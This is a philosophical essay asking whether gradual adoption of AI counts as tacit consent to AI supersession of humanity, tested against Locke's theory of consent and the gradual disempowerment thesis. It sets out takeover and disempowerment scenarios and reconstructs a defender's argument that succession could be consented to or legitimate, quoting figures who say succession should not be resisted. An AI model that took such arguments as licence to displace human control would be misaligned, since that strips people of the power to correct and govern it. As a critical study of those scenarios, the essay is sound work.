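# Whether gradual adoption of AI amounts to tacit consent to humanity being superseded

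## The question and the ideas it uses

Tacit consent is consent that people give by conduct or silence instead of words. Philosophers have mostly used the idea to explain why citizens who never signed anything might still owe obedience to a government. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that travelling on a country's roads was enough to give such consent. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same issue on a larger scale. People, firms and governments are adopting AI piece by piece for their own reasons, and some researchers expect the process to end in supersession, meaning that AI systems take control of the world's affairs from humans. If that happens without anyone deciding on it, it is unclear whether humanity will have consented by its conduct, and whether the result could be rightful if it had not.

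Each step in the gradual adoption of AI looks ordinary to the people taking it. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company starts using an AI assistant to draft letters because it saves her an hour a day. Her managers notice that the drafts need few corrections, and two years later they automate the claims department and keep three people for complaints. Competing insurers follow because their costs would otherwise be higher. The ministry that supervises insurers then receives more filings than its staff can read, so it buys a system to read them and later lets the system propose the rules. None of these people is reckless. The handler agreed to save time, the managers to reduce the wage bill, and the minister to sign a procurement contract. If the same thing happens in banks, hospitals and armies, human beings may end up with little say over how they live, and it is hard to identify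 a step at which any of them agreed to that.

### Losing control and ceasing to exist

Supersession could mean disempowerment, in which humans live on, perhaps in some comfort, but are no longer in charge, or it could mean extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) strictly distinguish these outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Extinction means that no member of the species is left alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Humans could be disempowered while their population remained large, healthy and prosperous. Evidence that AI could cause one outcome is not by itself evidence that it could cause the other.

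Most of the argument about consent concerns loss of control, since the traditional question is whether people have accepted a power that they continue to live under. Extinction is a secondary concern, relevant because loss of control might lead to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that human life takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and that people who could no longer influence where resources go might lose the means to live. It quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with the last people probably dying between 2040 and 2050. His estimate is a personal judgement and was not derived from data.

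### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that happens through many small steps, without any seizure of power. They start by observing that large social systems now mostly give people a good part of what they want. People secure some of this deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part, they argue, comes about because these systems have never been able to run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

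In the economy, wages tie production to what people want. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because her own work gives her the money to pay them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the gross domestic product of the United States, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to others. The calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to choose which sum to do. An AI system that can also choose the sum replaces the worker instead of making her more productive, and money then stops going mainly to the people whose wants used to steer production. Even cautious managers face pressure to adopt such systems, because a firm that has humans check every decision will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. When people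 expect a job to disappear, they do not train for it and employers do not pay to train them, which speeds up the replacement by leaving fewer humans able to do the work.

Culture's tie to people is less obvious. Beliefs, practices and stories have always needed human hosts, and Kulveit and colleagues use the theory of cultural evolution to explain why this protected people. A practice that helped its community tended to spread with it, and one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited the harm an idea could do. Once AI systems write, select and even consume much of what circulates, an idea could flourish without benefiting any human. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, the coverage entered the training data of later models,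 and the personality proved easy to elicit from other companies' models too. The harm was small, and the case is evidence only that machines can help carry a cultural pattern, not that human culture is losing its influence.

Finally, states have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out orders, and governments that wanted skilled workers and willing armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. That reason weakens if AI companies' profits fund the state and automated systems do the policing and paperwork. Protest, the citizens' last resort, also becomes less effective, because a government with good enough surveillance can stop a protest before it starts. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Rentier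 states, which live on oil or similar revenue and answer less to the people they govern, are the closest thing to a historical test. They are only a partial test, because they rely less on their citizens for taxes but still need human soldiers and clerks.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check. Their best illustration is the most popular remedy, in which the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People keep their purchasing power but depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that gain from automation can spend the gains on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. People and institutions following their local incentives are enough to keep this going, even if no AI system plots against anyone. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, humans stay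 rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks, and fast growth may hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run activities outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The sociological objection is that this account leaves out how people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that every feedback loop in it makes the danger worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects mobilisation, open conflict and shifts in public feeling to change this course or even reverse it. The charge is a little harsh, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, think intervention is still possible, and list measures that might help. They reply that pressure in one system spills over into the rest and makes coordination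 difficult, which is a reason to expect weaker resistance but doesn't show how strong it would be. The dispute matters for tacit consent, which depends on people not objecting. If Jedlička is right, there may be much less silence to interpret as consent.

### When dependence becomes disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper about the real-world use of language models, argues that deferring to an AI does not in itself disempower a user. Much depends on whether it leaves her with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically hers. The paper contrasts this individual disempowerment with the more permanent, structural loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people have fewer and fewer ways to influence the systems around them.

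Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter test for humanity as a whole. Humanity is permanently disempowered only if humans have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and every realistic means of restoring that influence has gone for good. Meaningful influence requires that people can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not have to supervise each action or understand each component. Dependence, temporary delegation or an interruption of control does not meet the test, however extensive.

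They use two quantities to keep the present state of affairs apart from the outlook. The first, H<sub>agency</sub>(t), runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence humans have at time t. The second is a conditional probability,

Q<sub>agency</sub> = P(not E<sub>agency</sub> | F),

where F is some hazardous process involving AI and E<sub>agency</sub> is the permanent loss of human agency. A low H means that humans have little influence now. A low Q means that, given the process, they will probably lose it permanently. Neither shows that the loss has already become permanent, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no measured value for either; the symbols serve to stop an argument from sliding from "people depend on this" to "people can never undo this".

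As long as the imaginary ministry could cancel the contract, hire examiners and write its own rules again, even slowly and at great expense, it is merely dependent. If nobody still knows how to examine an insurer, no school teaches it, and the insurers' systems accept only machine-written rules, the ministry may be unable to go back. Kulveit and colleagues also think the loss could become effectively irreversible, but on the stricter definition, much of what they call relative disempowerment would count as dependence that people might still reverse.

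### Consent

In political philosophy, consent is an act that changes who has a right to do what. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines it as giving someone else a special right to act in an area where normally only the giver is free to act. A woman who lets a friend handle her finances gives him a right he did not have, and takes on an obligation not to interfere while he exercises it. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes the effect of this kind of consent as releasing people from duties. Kent Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, reports near-universal agreement that valid consent can make an impermissible act permissible. He rejects this view, partly because the reasons for and against an act exist before anyone consents to it, and he finds it puzzling that a person's consent could add to them or take any away. An appeal to humanity's consent depends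 on the common view, and would be pointless if Hurtig were right.

People can sometimes consent by staying silent. Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether there are any objections. The members are awake and have heard him, but they say nothing. They have thereby given him the right to move the meeting and obligated themselves to attend. "Tacit" describes only how they consented, and their consent is as binding as if they had spoken.

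Consent is not always binding, though. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), also by Simmons, lists what binding consent requires. People must be competent, intend to consent, and consent to something that consent can authorise, which in most legal systems excludes becoming a slave. The two remaining requirements matter most for AI. Under the knowledge condition, people must know, or it must be fair to expect them to know, that they are consenting and to what. Under the voluntariness condition, they must act freely enough, so coercion, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage can invalidate their consent.

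Consent is different from approval. A board member who hates Tuesdays may still consent to the change to Tuesday, while an employee who is delighted by it has not consented to anything. John Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes, says that consent means agreeing "to" something, not agreeing "with" it. Predicting something is not consenting to it either, so someone who expects AI systems to run the economy in twenty years has not given anyone the right to run it. Most claims about what people would have said if asked also fail to show consent. In the Routledge entry, such a claim counts for an unconscious patient who would have agreed to treatment had she been able to, but the other versions are disguised arguments that an arrangement is good. Nor does benefiting from something, even greatly, show that a person consented to it. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, points out that we do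 not normally think a person who does others unrequested favours has gained a right to direct them.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of an arrangement of power, as distinct from whether its results are good. Simmons compares a state to a business, which may be efficient, generous and useful to its willing customers but still has no right to make someone a customer and send her the bill. He thinks a state's virtues may justify having it, but only the actual history of its dealings with a particular person can give it a right to rule her. Philip Pettit draws a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). For him, a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so it can be either one without being the other.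 An AI-run world with excellent hospitals and no poverty could therefore still lack legitimacy.

Lawfulness does not settle the question either. Every step in the insurance story could comply with employment law, contract law and the rules on public procurement. Simmons grants that coming to power by the accepted rules counts in a regime's favour, but denies that this alone gives it a right to rule anyone. He also denies that popular support is enough. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe it is, but Simmons objects that a government could then create its own legitimacy by indoctrination. The objection has some force here because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to acquire a great deal of influence over culture.

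Some philosophers do not accept such a wide gap between good government and rightful government. Immanuel Kant thought that people have a duty to enter a civil state whether or not they consent. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would. These theories are also hard to apply to AI, because they concern rulers who claim a right to be obeyed, and gradual disempowerment might produce no ruler, only many systems that people can no longer do without.

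Two positions in the debate concern consent and two concern legitimacy. A person can think that nobody has consented and still think the outcome is legitimate.

- People who take up AI freely, and keep using it when they could stop, tacitly consent to the supersession that their choices bring about.
- Taking up AI is not consent to supersession, because people do not know that they are agreeing to it, do not intend to, or are not free to refuse.
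- A succession from humans to AI could be legitimate although nobody consented to it or decided on it.
- A succession that nobody decided on would be illegitimate for that very reason, however good its results.

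## What Locke said about tacit consent

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke argued that people are by nature free and equal, so lawful political authority over them can come only from their consent (section 95). He was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who had traced the power of kings back to Adam's power as a father. Since most people have never expressly agreed to their government, Locke relied on tacit consent. He also used the idea to explain how money made people unequal and how fathers became kings. Those two passages are more relevant to the spread of AI than his famous remarks about obeying the law.

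### Roads, lodgings and estates

Locke discusses tacit consent to obey the law in chapter VIII of the *Second Treatise of Government*. In section 119 he says nobody doubts that a man who expressly joins a society becomes a full member of it, but it is harder to say what should count as tacit consent and how far it binds. He answers that anyone who has "any possessions, or enjoyment, of any part of the dominions" of a government tacitly consents to its laws and must obey them while the enjoyment lasts. This includes the heir to an estate, someone who takes a lodging for a week, a traveller on the highway, and ultimately anyone in the territory.

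Tacit consent is easy to give, but it commits people to little. In section 121 Locke says the obligation to obey a government that comes from enjoying land "begins and ends with the enjoyment". A landowner who has given only tacit consent can sell his estate and join another commonwealth, or start a new one on empty land. In section 122 he adds that foreigners may live their whole lives under a government, enjoy its protection and owe it obedience, and still not be members of the society. He compares them to a guest who follows the rules of the house while he stays. Only an express promise makes someone a member, and it binds him permanently unless the government dissolves or formally casts him out.

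On this model, a claims handler who drafts letters with an AI assistant must keep to the supplier's terms while she uses it, but owes the supplier nothing more once she stops. Her use does not make her a party to any larger arrangement.

Section 117 offers more support to the view that humanity is consenting to being superseded. Locke suggests there that people believe they are born subjects because they overlook their own consent. Each person gives it separately on coming of age, "and not in a multitude together", so people don't notice it and assume it never happened. Perhaps humanity is agreeing to AI rule in the same way, one purchase at a time. But Locke's heir is taking over an estate under an existing government whose terms he can find out. The passage also fits awkwardly with section 122, because it treats the heir as becoming a member of the society simply by accepting the land.

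Even if most people had tacitly accepted rule by AI, under Locke's theory they would have no authority to accept it for the rest. Locke lets a majority decide for everyone only after every individual has agreed to form one community. He accepts majority rule because unanimity on each question is "next to impossible ever to be had". In section 128, he describes mankind as a natural community, but its members have never agreed to follow a majority.

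David Hume and Simmons both denied that living in a country amounts to consenting to its government. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, answers Simmons by applying ordinary legal reasoning to what Locke wrote. He reads tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that a person has actually consented. Courts often rely on such presumptions. For example, a judge may assume that a properly addressed letter arrived unless the addressee shows that it did not. Similarly, a traveller is presumed to have agreed to the rules of the road until something shows that she has not. Davis holds that express consent arises chiefly when a person seeks to vote, rather than when she takes an oath or casts the vote.

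This reading shifts the burden of proof to the daily user of AI, who would have to show that she did not accept humanity being superseded. Simmons would instead require the other side to show that she did. The presumption of acceptance must still be reasonable, however. The rules of the road are in force when the traveller sets out, and the claims handler can read her software licence. But nobody has told her that she is helping to hand the insurance business to machines, and she could rebut the presumption by saying that she had never thought of it. Davis grants that Locke's theory, read his way, fails all four tests that philosophers commonly apply to theories of a duty to obey the law. He concludes that the tests are too strict, though a less sympathetic reader could conclude that the theory is too weak.

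### Money

Locke thought that holdings stayed small before people had money. A man owns what he gathers or farms by his own labour, but only as much as he can use before it spoils. If he lets a hundred bushels of apples rot, he has taken other people's share. In section 46, Locke allows him to swap plums that would rot in a week for nuts that will last a year, and then swap the nuts for a piece of metal because he likes its colour. He can keep the metal all his life, since nothing goes to waste. Once his neighbours also accept metal for food, he has a reason to farm more land than his family needs, sell the surplus and hoard the proceeds.

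In section 50, Locke writes that gold and silver have their value "only from the consent of men". He concludes that by accepting them in exchange, people "have agreed to a disproportionate and unequal possession of the earth". They did so tacitly and voluntarily, before there was any government and without any formal compact.

Someone who thinks humanity can tacitly consent to being superseded needs almost exactly this argument, with AI in place of gold. People used money because it was useful to them, others did the same, and the practice changed who owned what. Locke treats them as having agreed to the change, and does not ask whether the first farmer to take a coin for his wheat foresaw the great estates. In section 45 he also says that peoples who have not joined in the use of money leave large tracts of land waste, and that this land still lies in common, which leaves it open to others.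 A country that refused AI might likewise lose out to those that adopted it, without having consented to anything.

Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant to make this argument. *Lockean Economics*, a dissertation, accepts that the consent argument fails but denies that Locke ever made it or wanted to justify global inequality. Schwember Aurgier (2025) gives money a much larger role and reads Locke as justifying property both by a person's own labour and by convention. Locke's wording favours the view that consent matters here, since he writes in section 36 that the agreement to value money introduced "(by consent) larger possessions, and a right to them".

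The main criticism of the argument, made in *By "fancy or agreement"*, is that consent to money can justify only the inequalities that result directly from buying and selling for money, not inequality in the original appropriation of land. Suppose that a potter and a weaver trade for coin and the potter ends up richer. Both agreed to the sales that enriched her, but neither agreed that a third person could fence off the valley. Similarly, customers who pay an AI company for its services agree that it should have the money, but they do not thereby agree that the company or its systems should control farmland, power stations or a ministry's rules.

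The criticism has considerable force against the argument that adopting AI is tacit consent, because most of what people would lose in gradual disempowerment is not part of the transactions they make. For example, people whose purchases weaken a worker's political influence are not buying that influence.

*By "fancy or agreement"* also denies that a money economy could develop in Locke's state of nature, the condition of people without a government. It argues that money is a political institution from the start. If so, people could not have settled the fairness of a monetary system by private exchange before politics began.

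Locke's economic work suggests that he did not think accepting money had settled the matter for good. In the 1690s he advised the English government on interest rates and on reminting the coinage. Many historians believe that he wanted to put money beyond the reach of politics, but *Trust and Distributive Justice in John Locke's Politics of Money* (2021) disputes this. It argues that consent to money changes once people form a government, because they give up their natural freedom to use money or not in return for benefits such as a secure currency. Decisions about who gains or loses from monetary policy then remain open to political judgement. Locke ends section 50 by saying that under governments "the laws regulate the right of property". People who accepted coins could therefore still change the rules through a legislature. Supersession would remove that power, so consent to money is a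 poor model for consent to supersession.

Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, finds a further limit that applies even if every exchange is fair. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that any distribution of property is acceptable if each step towards it respected everyone's rights, and he believed Locke agreed. Layman thinks Nozick misread Locke. For Locke, the purpose of the law of nature is to preserve people, which Layman takes to include freedom from other people's arbitrary power as well as food and shelter. Large estates may leave most people better fed but dependent on the owners. On this reading, that outcome is morally objectionable even though nobody's rights have been violated, and people acquire a duty to set up a civil government to correct it.

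This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. If Layman is right, a defender of supersession cannot cite Locke to argue that it is legitimate because each purchase was innocent. Scholars still disagree about the text, and Layman says that most find a different limit in it, a rule that whoever takes land must leave enough for others. That rule would not help the defender much either.

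### From father to king

Locke needed to explain why the earliest known governments were mostly monarchies, since Filmer's followers took this as proof that fathers rule by natural right. In sections 74 to 76, he describes a family living far from any government. The children grow up taking their quarrels to their father. When they are adults, he is still the obvious person to settle them, so they let him continue, by "a tacit, and scarce avoidable consent". Nothing seems to have changed, but he now governs adults who could have refused, and in this way fathers become monarchs "by an insensible change".

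In section 107, Locke explains that nobody thought of setting limits on rulers because these people had never lived under a tyrant and had little property for one to covet. In section 110, the eldest son takes over, each generation grows up under the arrangement, and "every one acquiesced, till time seemed to have confirmed it" and to have settled a right of succession by prescription, meaning through long possession that nobody challenged.

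He immediately adds the condition that, however one man came to rule, "no body was intrusted with it but for the public good and safety". The power is a trust, like money that someone holds for another person's benefit. In section 111, Locke says that when later rulers, encouraged by flatterers, used this power for themselves, people began to examine where it had come from and look for ways to restrain it. He insists in section 163 that rulers lose nothing of their own when the people limit their power by law, because the people only ever meant them to have it for the public good.

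The imaginary ministry could follow a similar path. Its system proposes sensible rules for several years, so the officials check fewer of them, and new recruits never learn to write rules without it. Nobody sets limits because nothing has gone wrong. Locke saw a danger in this kind of success. In section 166 he repeats the saying that good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because successors with other aims treat the discretion people allowed a good ruler as a right of the office. If a later version of the ministry's system served the insurers at the public's expense, the earlier version's good record would not oblige anyone to obey the later one.

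The comparison has a gap, because a trust needs someone who can keep it or break it. Locke's monarch is a person whom his subjects can accuse and remove, but gradual disempowerment might spread control across thousands of systems and the firms that run them. People could then agree that the trust had failed and still not know whom to dismiss.

The story of the patriarch is more helpful to the defender on the question of freedom. Locke counted the children's "scarce avoidable" consent as consent, although they had few alternatives. In section 186 he says that promises extorted by force do not bind, but his examples are a sword at the breast and a thief's pistol. The insurer that automates because its rivals have lower costs faces no such threat. Locke is stricter about people whose ancestors were conquered; in section 192 he says that they cannot have consented until they are fully free to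 choose their government, or at least have standing laws to which they or their representatives freely agreed. He does not explain why the patriarch's children should meet a lower standard, and a critic of the AI case could fairly ask for the higher one.

### What nobody can consent to

Locke thought that people cannot consent to some things, whether expressly or tacitly. In section 23 of the 1764 edition, whose editor worked from a copy with Locke's last corrections, he writes that a man "cannot, by compact, or his own consent, enslave himself to any one". He argues on religious grounds that human beings belong to God, who made them, so nobody has the power to end his own life, and nobody can give a master a power he does not have. Readers who reject the theology may still accept that people cannot consent to their own enslavement.

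Locke's rule against consenting to slavery applies only to absolute, arbitrary power, including the power to kill. He allows people to sell their labour for a time. In section 24 he says that the Jews who sold themselves had sold themselves only to "drudgery", since their masters could not kill them and had to free them after an injury such as a lost eye. AI systems would be masters in Locke's sense if they had arbitrary power over people's lives and nobody could restrain them, but not if they ran most of the economy under laws that people could enforce.

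Section 135 applies the same reasoning to lawmakers: "no body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". A legislature holds only the powers its people gave it, so it can never have a right "to destroy, enslave, or designedly to impoverish the subjects". That rules out consent to human extinction. It is less decisive about poverty, because of the word "designedly": in gradual disempowerment, people might lose their livelihoods without anyone intending it. Locke partly answers this in section 131, where he says that no rational creature can be supposed to change his condition in order to be worse off. If so, it would be wrong to interpret people's use of AI as agreement to a ruinous outcome, even an unplanned one.

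Locke also thought that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws. In section 141 he writes that the people gave their representatives a power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", so only the people can appoint new lawmakers. A parliament could use AI to draft a bill, and presumably every bill, as long as its members could still read, amend and reject them. If it enacted whatever a system produced because it could no longer do anything else, it would have given away a power it had no right to give away.

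Locke held that parents cannot consent for their descendants. He writes in section 116 that a man "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", because a grown son is as free as his father was. The father may attach conditions to his land, so that a son who wants it must accept the government that comes with it. By the same reasoning, the first users of AI could not commit their grandchildren to living under it. The grandchildren might consent for themselves by accepting an AI-run economy as their inheritance, provided they could also turn it down.

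Finally, Locke says in section 217 that if a prince or legislature delivers the people "into the subjection of a foreign power", the government dissolves, because this defeats the people's purpose in entering society, which was to remain "one intire, free, independent society, to be governed by its own laws". AI systems are not a foreign nation, but Locke says in section 239 that whether the new master is one "signifies nothing", because the injury is the loss of liberty. He quotes Barclay, a champion of absolute monarchy, as admitting that a king who gives away his kingdom loses his own power and passes no right to the recipient.

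An act of delivery is harder to find in the AI case, since no minister signs the country over. But Locke thought governments could also dissolve through neglect. In section 219 he describes a ruler who "neglects and abandons that charge" until the laws cannot be enforced, and in section 218 he blames members of the legislature who fail to hinder an attack on the government when they could. A state that slowly lost the ability to govern might fit these passages better than the passage about foreign powers.

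Locke's limits on human rulers might not apply to a more capable kind of being. He denies in section 54 that superior ability gives anyone jurisdiction over other people, and in section 70 he says the same of benefits that deserve gratitude. But he bases this on the equality of creatures "of the same species and rank". The only superior he recognises is God, who could set one person over another by a clear declaration. He never considered an intelligent machine, and whether his denial extends to one depends on whether the freedom he describes is a right humans hold against everyone or only against each other.

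### Lapsing consent and a permanent outcome

The kind of tacit consent that Locke finds in using a highway cannot make supersession permanent, because under section 121 the obligation ends when the enjoyment ends. A defender might answer that the consent will never lapse, because every generation will go on using AI. But continued use shows consent only if the user could stop. Locke's landowner consents by staying because he could sell his estate and join another society, or found one in any place that is "free and unpossessed". A ministry that can no longer write rules without its AI system has no such alternative, so its continued use no longer shows consent, and its earlier consent covered only the time when it could have stopped.

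Locke's account of money gives the defender a better argument, because the effects of using money outlast the consent. A man who stops using it does not regain land that others have acquired, and Locke speaks of a right to the larger holdings. He evidently believed that tacit consent could create lasting property rights. On the most generous reading, people's use of AI might therefore entitle AI companies to keep enormous fortunes under human law. It would not entitle the companies or their systems to govern. Locke requires an express promise for that in section 122, and even an express promise could not bind the promisers' children or create absolute power.

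On Locke's account, years of silence would not amount to consent. He says in section 225 that people will put up with "great mistakes" and many bad laws without revolting, and he does not treat their patience as a surrender of their rights. In section 192 he defends the right of Greek Christians to throw off Turkish rule whenever they had the opportunity, however long they had lived under it. He also thought that people may act before they lose their liberty. In section 220 he says that telling people they may look for a remedy only once the old legislature has gone amounts to telling them to "expect relief when it is too late".

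Locke's account of when people will act is less suited to AI. He says people rouse themselves after "a long train of abuses", when events all tending the same way "make the design visible". In gradual disempowerment, events may all tend the same way without anyone intending the result. Locke offers little guidance about such a danger, and people who waited for evidence of a plot might wait until they could no longer do anything.

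Locke does leave room for a great deal of dependence. People could rely on AI systems for most of their affairs over many generations, with each generation consenting for itself. But they would have to keep the power that Locke, in section 240, gives to anyone who appoints a deputy: "to discard him, when he fails in his trust". In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, that would be dependence without permanent disempowerment.

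## The case that adopting AI is a form of consent

Locke's texts give little support to permanent rule by AI, but some recent philosophers defend tacit consent without relying on his limits. With their help, a defender can build the following argument:

1. People, firms and governments take up AI freely, because it is useful to them.
2. Researchers and AI companies have publicly warned that this may end with AI systems in control.
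3. Anyone who dislikes that prospect can object, by refusing to use AI, protesting, or voting for politicians who would restrict it.
4. Most people do not object.
5. People consent to where a practice leads if they freely take part in it, have had fair warning and could object but do not.
6. Therefore most people tacitly consent to supersession.

Supersession here means loss of control, not extinction.

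Critics of this argument are easier to find than people who defend all of it. Sigal Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, says people commonly claim that using AI proves consent to what the major companies are doing. Samuel rejects the claim and names nobody who makes it. The claim is also narrower than the argument above, since someone could consent to what the companies do now without accepting supersession. Some prominent people do welcome supersession, but for reasons other than consent. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google's co-founder Larry Page calls superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession".

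Other writers supply parts of the argument. The warnings in premise 2 come partly from OpenAI, which wrote of "potentially catastrophic" risks in November 2025, as Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development* reported. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, named humanity losing control of the future to AI as one of two major ways progress could go badly, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. A month later Sienicki and Sienicki described how individually reasonable decisions could together weaken the institutions through which humans challenge decisions and revise objectives. Premise 5, the step from taking part to consenting, needs support from philosophy.

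### Consent without meaning to

The best support comes from a defence of the residence theory, the view that adults consent to a state's authority by continuing to live in it. Most political philosophers have abandoned this theory because they think consent must be voluntary, informed and intentional, and few residents meet all three conditions. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, replies that consent does not have to be intentional and that the other two conditions are easier to meet than critics suppose. He counts staying as voluntary if a person wants to stay, even if she could not leave. But both *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) and *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) treat a lack of alternatives as a serious obstacle to consent.

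On a visit to Barbados, Puryear read on a sign outside the port terminal that anyone who entered was consenting to screening or inspection. He understood this and walked in. He wanted to reach the streets of Bridgetown, and had no wish to let anyone search him or to tell the officials that they could. He argues that he consented all the same, because he entered voluntarily and knew what entering would count as. If there had been no sign and he had no other way of knowing, he would have had a valid complaint.

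The claims handler is in Puryear's position when she accepts the terms of her AI assistant. She wants her letters written, but if the terms allow the supplier to keep her drafts, it doesn't matter that handing them over wasn't her aim. A defender of the consent view can fairly say that wanting only to save an hour doesn't rule out consent.

The claims handler's case differs from the port's because the port had a sign. Puryear defines tacit consent as consent given through an act that does not normally serve to give consent but does so in a particular setting, and the sign created that setting. No notice tells the claims handler that using her assistant counts as agreeing to AI systems taking control. Even if her supplier printed one, it would be strange, because the supplier would be asking on behalf of systems that other firms and governments own, whereas the port authority wanted permission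 for searches by its own officers.

Puryear goes further on consent given by doing nothing. He adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which a party host sets no closing time but warns that guests who are still there after ten will be agreeing to a credit card charge for cleaning. One guest hears this but becomes absorbed in conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the host may charge her even though she never intended to stay, because she knew the condition and nobody prevented her from leaving.

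This example fits the gradual adoption of AI better, because much of that adoption happens through inertia. Suppose the ministry's contract renews automatically each year, and the supplier announces an update that lets the system propose rules as well as read filings. No official ever decides to keep the system, but on Puryear's view the ministry still owes the renewal fee and has accepted the new function.

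But the host named an hour and a price, and the guest could look at the clock. Nobody has set a time after which people who still use AI will have accepted its rule, and in gradual disempowerment they might discover that the time had passed only when they tried to stop using it. The host could also set conditions because it was the host's house, whereas no company or government has that kind of authority over the world economy.

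Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, reaches a similar conclusion by changing Simmons's boardroom example. One member is daydreaming when the chairman moves the meeting and asks for objections. Edward thinks the member's silence can still count as consent, because the member could have paid attention and is responsible for not doing so. He proposes replacing intention with responsibility as the condition for consent. This would still protect people from others claiming rights over them, but people could not escape an obligation through their own carelessness. Someone who skips every article about the dangers of AI seems to be in a similar position to the daydreamer.

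Two details of Edward's discussion make it less useful to the defender. He repeats Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent, including a reasonable period for objections and a fairly easy way to make them. The chairman met both by asking a question and waiting, but nobody has asked humanity about supersession. Edward also suggests that people who believe in unintentional consent could deny that it ever creates political obligations, even if it can oblige someone to attend a meeting, because becoming politically bound without knowing it may be so bad. Supersession concerns who governs, so this exception would presumably cover it.

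### What people should have known

Puryear holds that a person can consent without realising it if she should have realised it. He borrows a case from Simmons, in which a man orders food in a restaurant without understanding that he will have to pay. The man owes the money if he should have known how restaurants work, but not if his ignorance is excusable.

The diner closely resembles someone who signs up for a free month of an AI service and then refuses to pay for the second. Whether the comparison extends to supersession depends on how much people should have learned from the public warnings. A minister who buys a system to write rules has advisers and a duty to ask where this might lead, so he has less excuse than the claims handler. But experts disagree about the long-term effect of AI, whereas any waiter could have told the diner that meals must be paid for.

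The warnings also meet only part of the knowledge condition. People may learn from them what adoption could lead to, but not that using AI counts as agreeing to it. In the same statement in which Altman warned of losing control, he insisted that AI must always serve people. If the port authority had warned visitors about searches but also said it would never allow one, walking into the terminal would not have been consent to a search.

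Harry Beran, another defender of the residence theory, tried to show that citizens already know enough to consent. In the argument that Puryear quotes, Beran claims that adults in states with universal education know three things:

- By remaining in a state when they come of age, they accept full membership of it.
- Accepting membership of a rule-governed association, without coercion or deception, puts them under an obligation to obey its rules.
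- The state is a rule-governed association.

Beran argues that people who remain in a state after coming of age become members of it and so oblige themselves to obey. He thinks those who fail to draw this conclusion may be negligent, since they ought to consider what their new status and rights mean. Simmons replied that ordinary people do not act as if coming of age made them members of anything, and called the accusation of negligence ridiculous.

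Puryear concedes that many people may not know they accept membership by staying in their country, but he thinks they should know. Educated travellers understand that they submit to a country's authority when they enter it. He thinks they could easily go on to see that people who freely stay at home submit to their own government in the same way.

Users of AI could make an equally small inference, from knowing that opening an account commits them to the supplier's terms to concluding that keeping it open does too. Inferring that they also accept supersession is a far larger step. Puryear's traveller and resident both submit to a government's authority within its borders, but the user would have to get from accepting one company's terms of service to accepting a change in who runs the world. Beran's argument is even harder to apply to AI because it depends on membership. A young citizen who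 comes of age gains a vote along with her obligations, whereas a person who starts using an AI product joins no association and gains no say over the companies or their systems.

### Silence as consent

Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent rather than appealing to residence. He argues that this definition allows tacit consent to become a key part of a theory of legitimacy, although philosophers often dismiss it as obviously implausible. If he is right, the argument about AI depends more on whether people object than on whether they use it.

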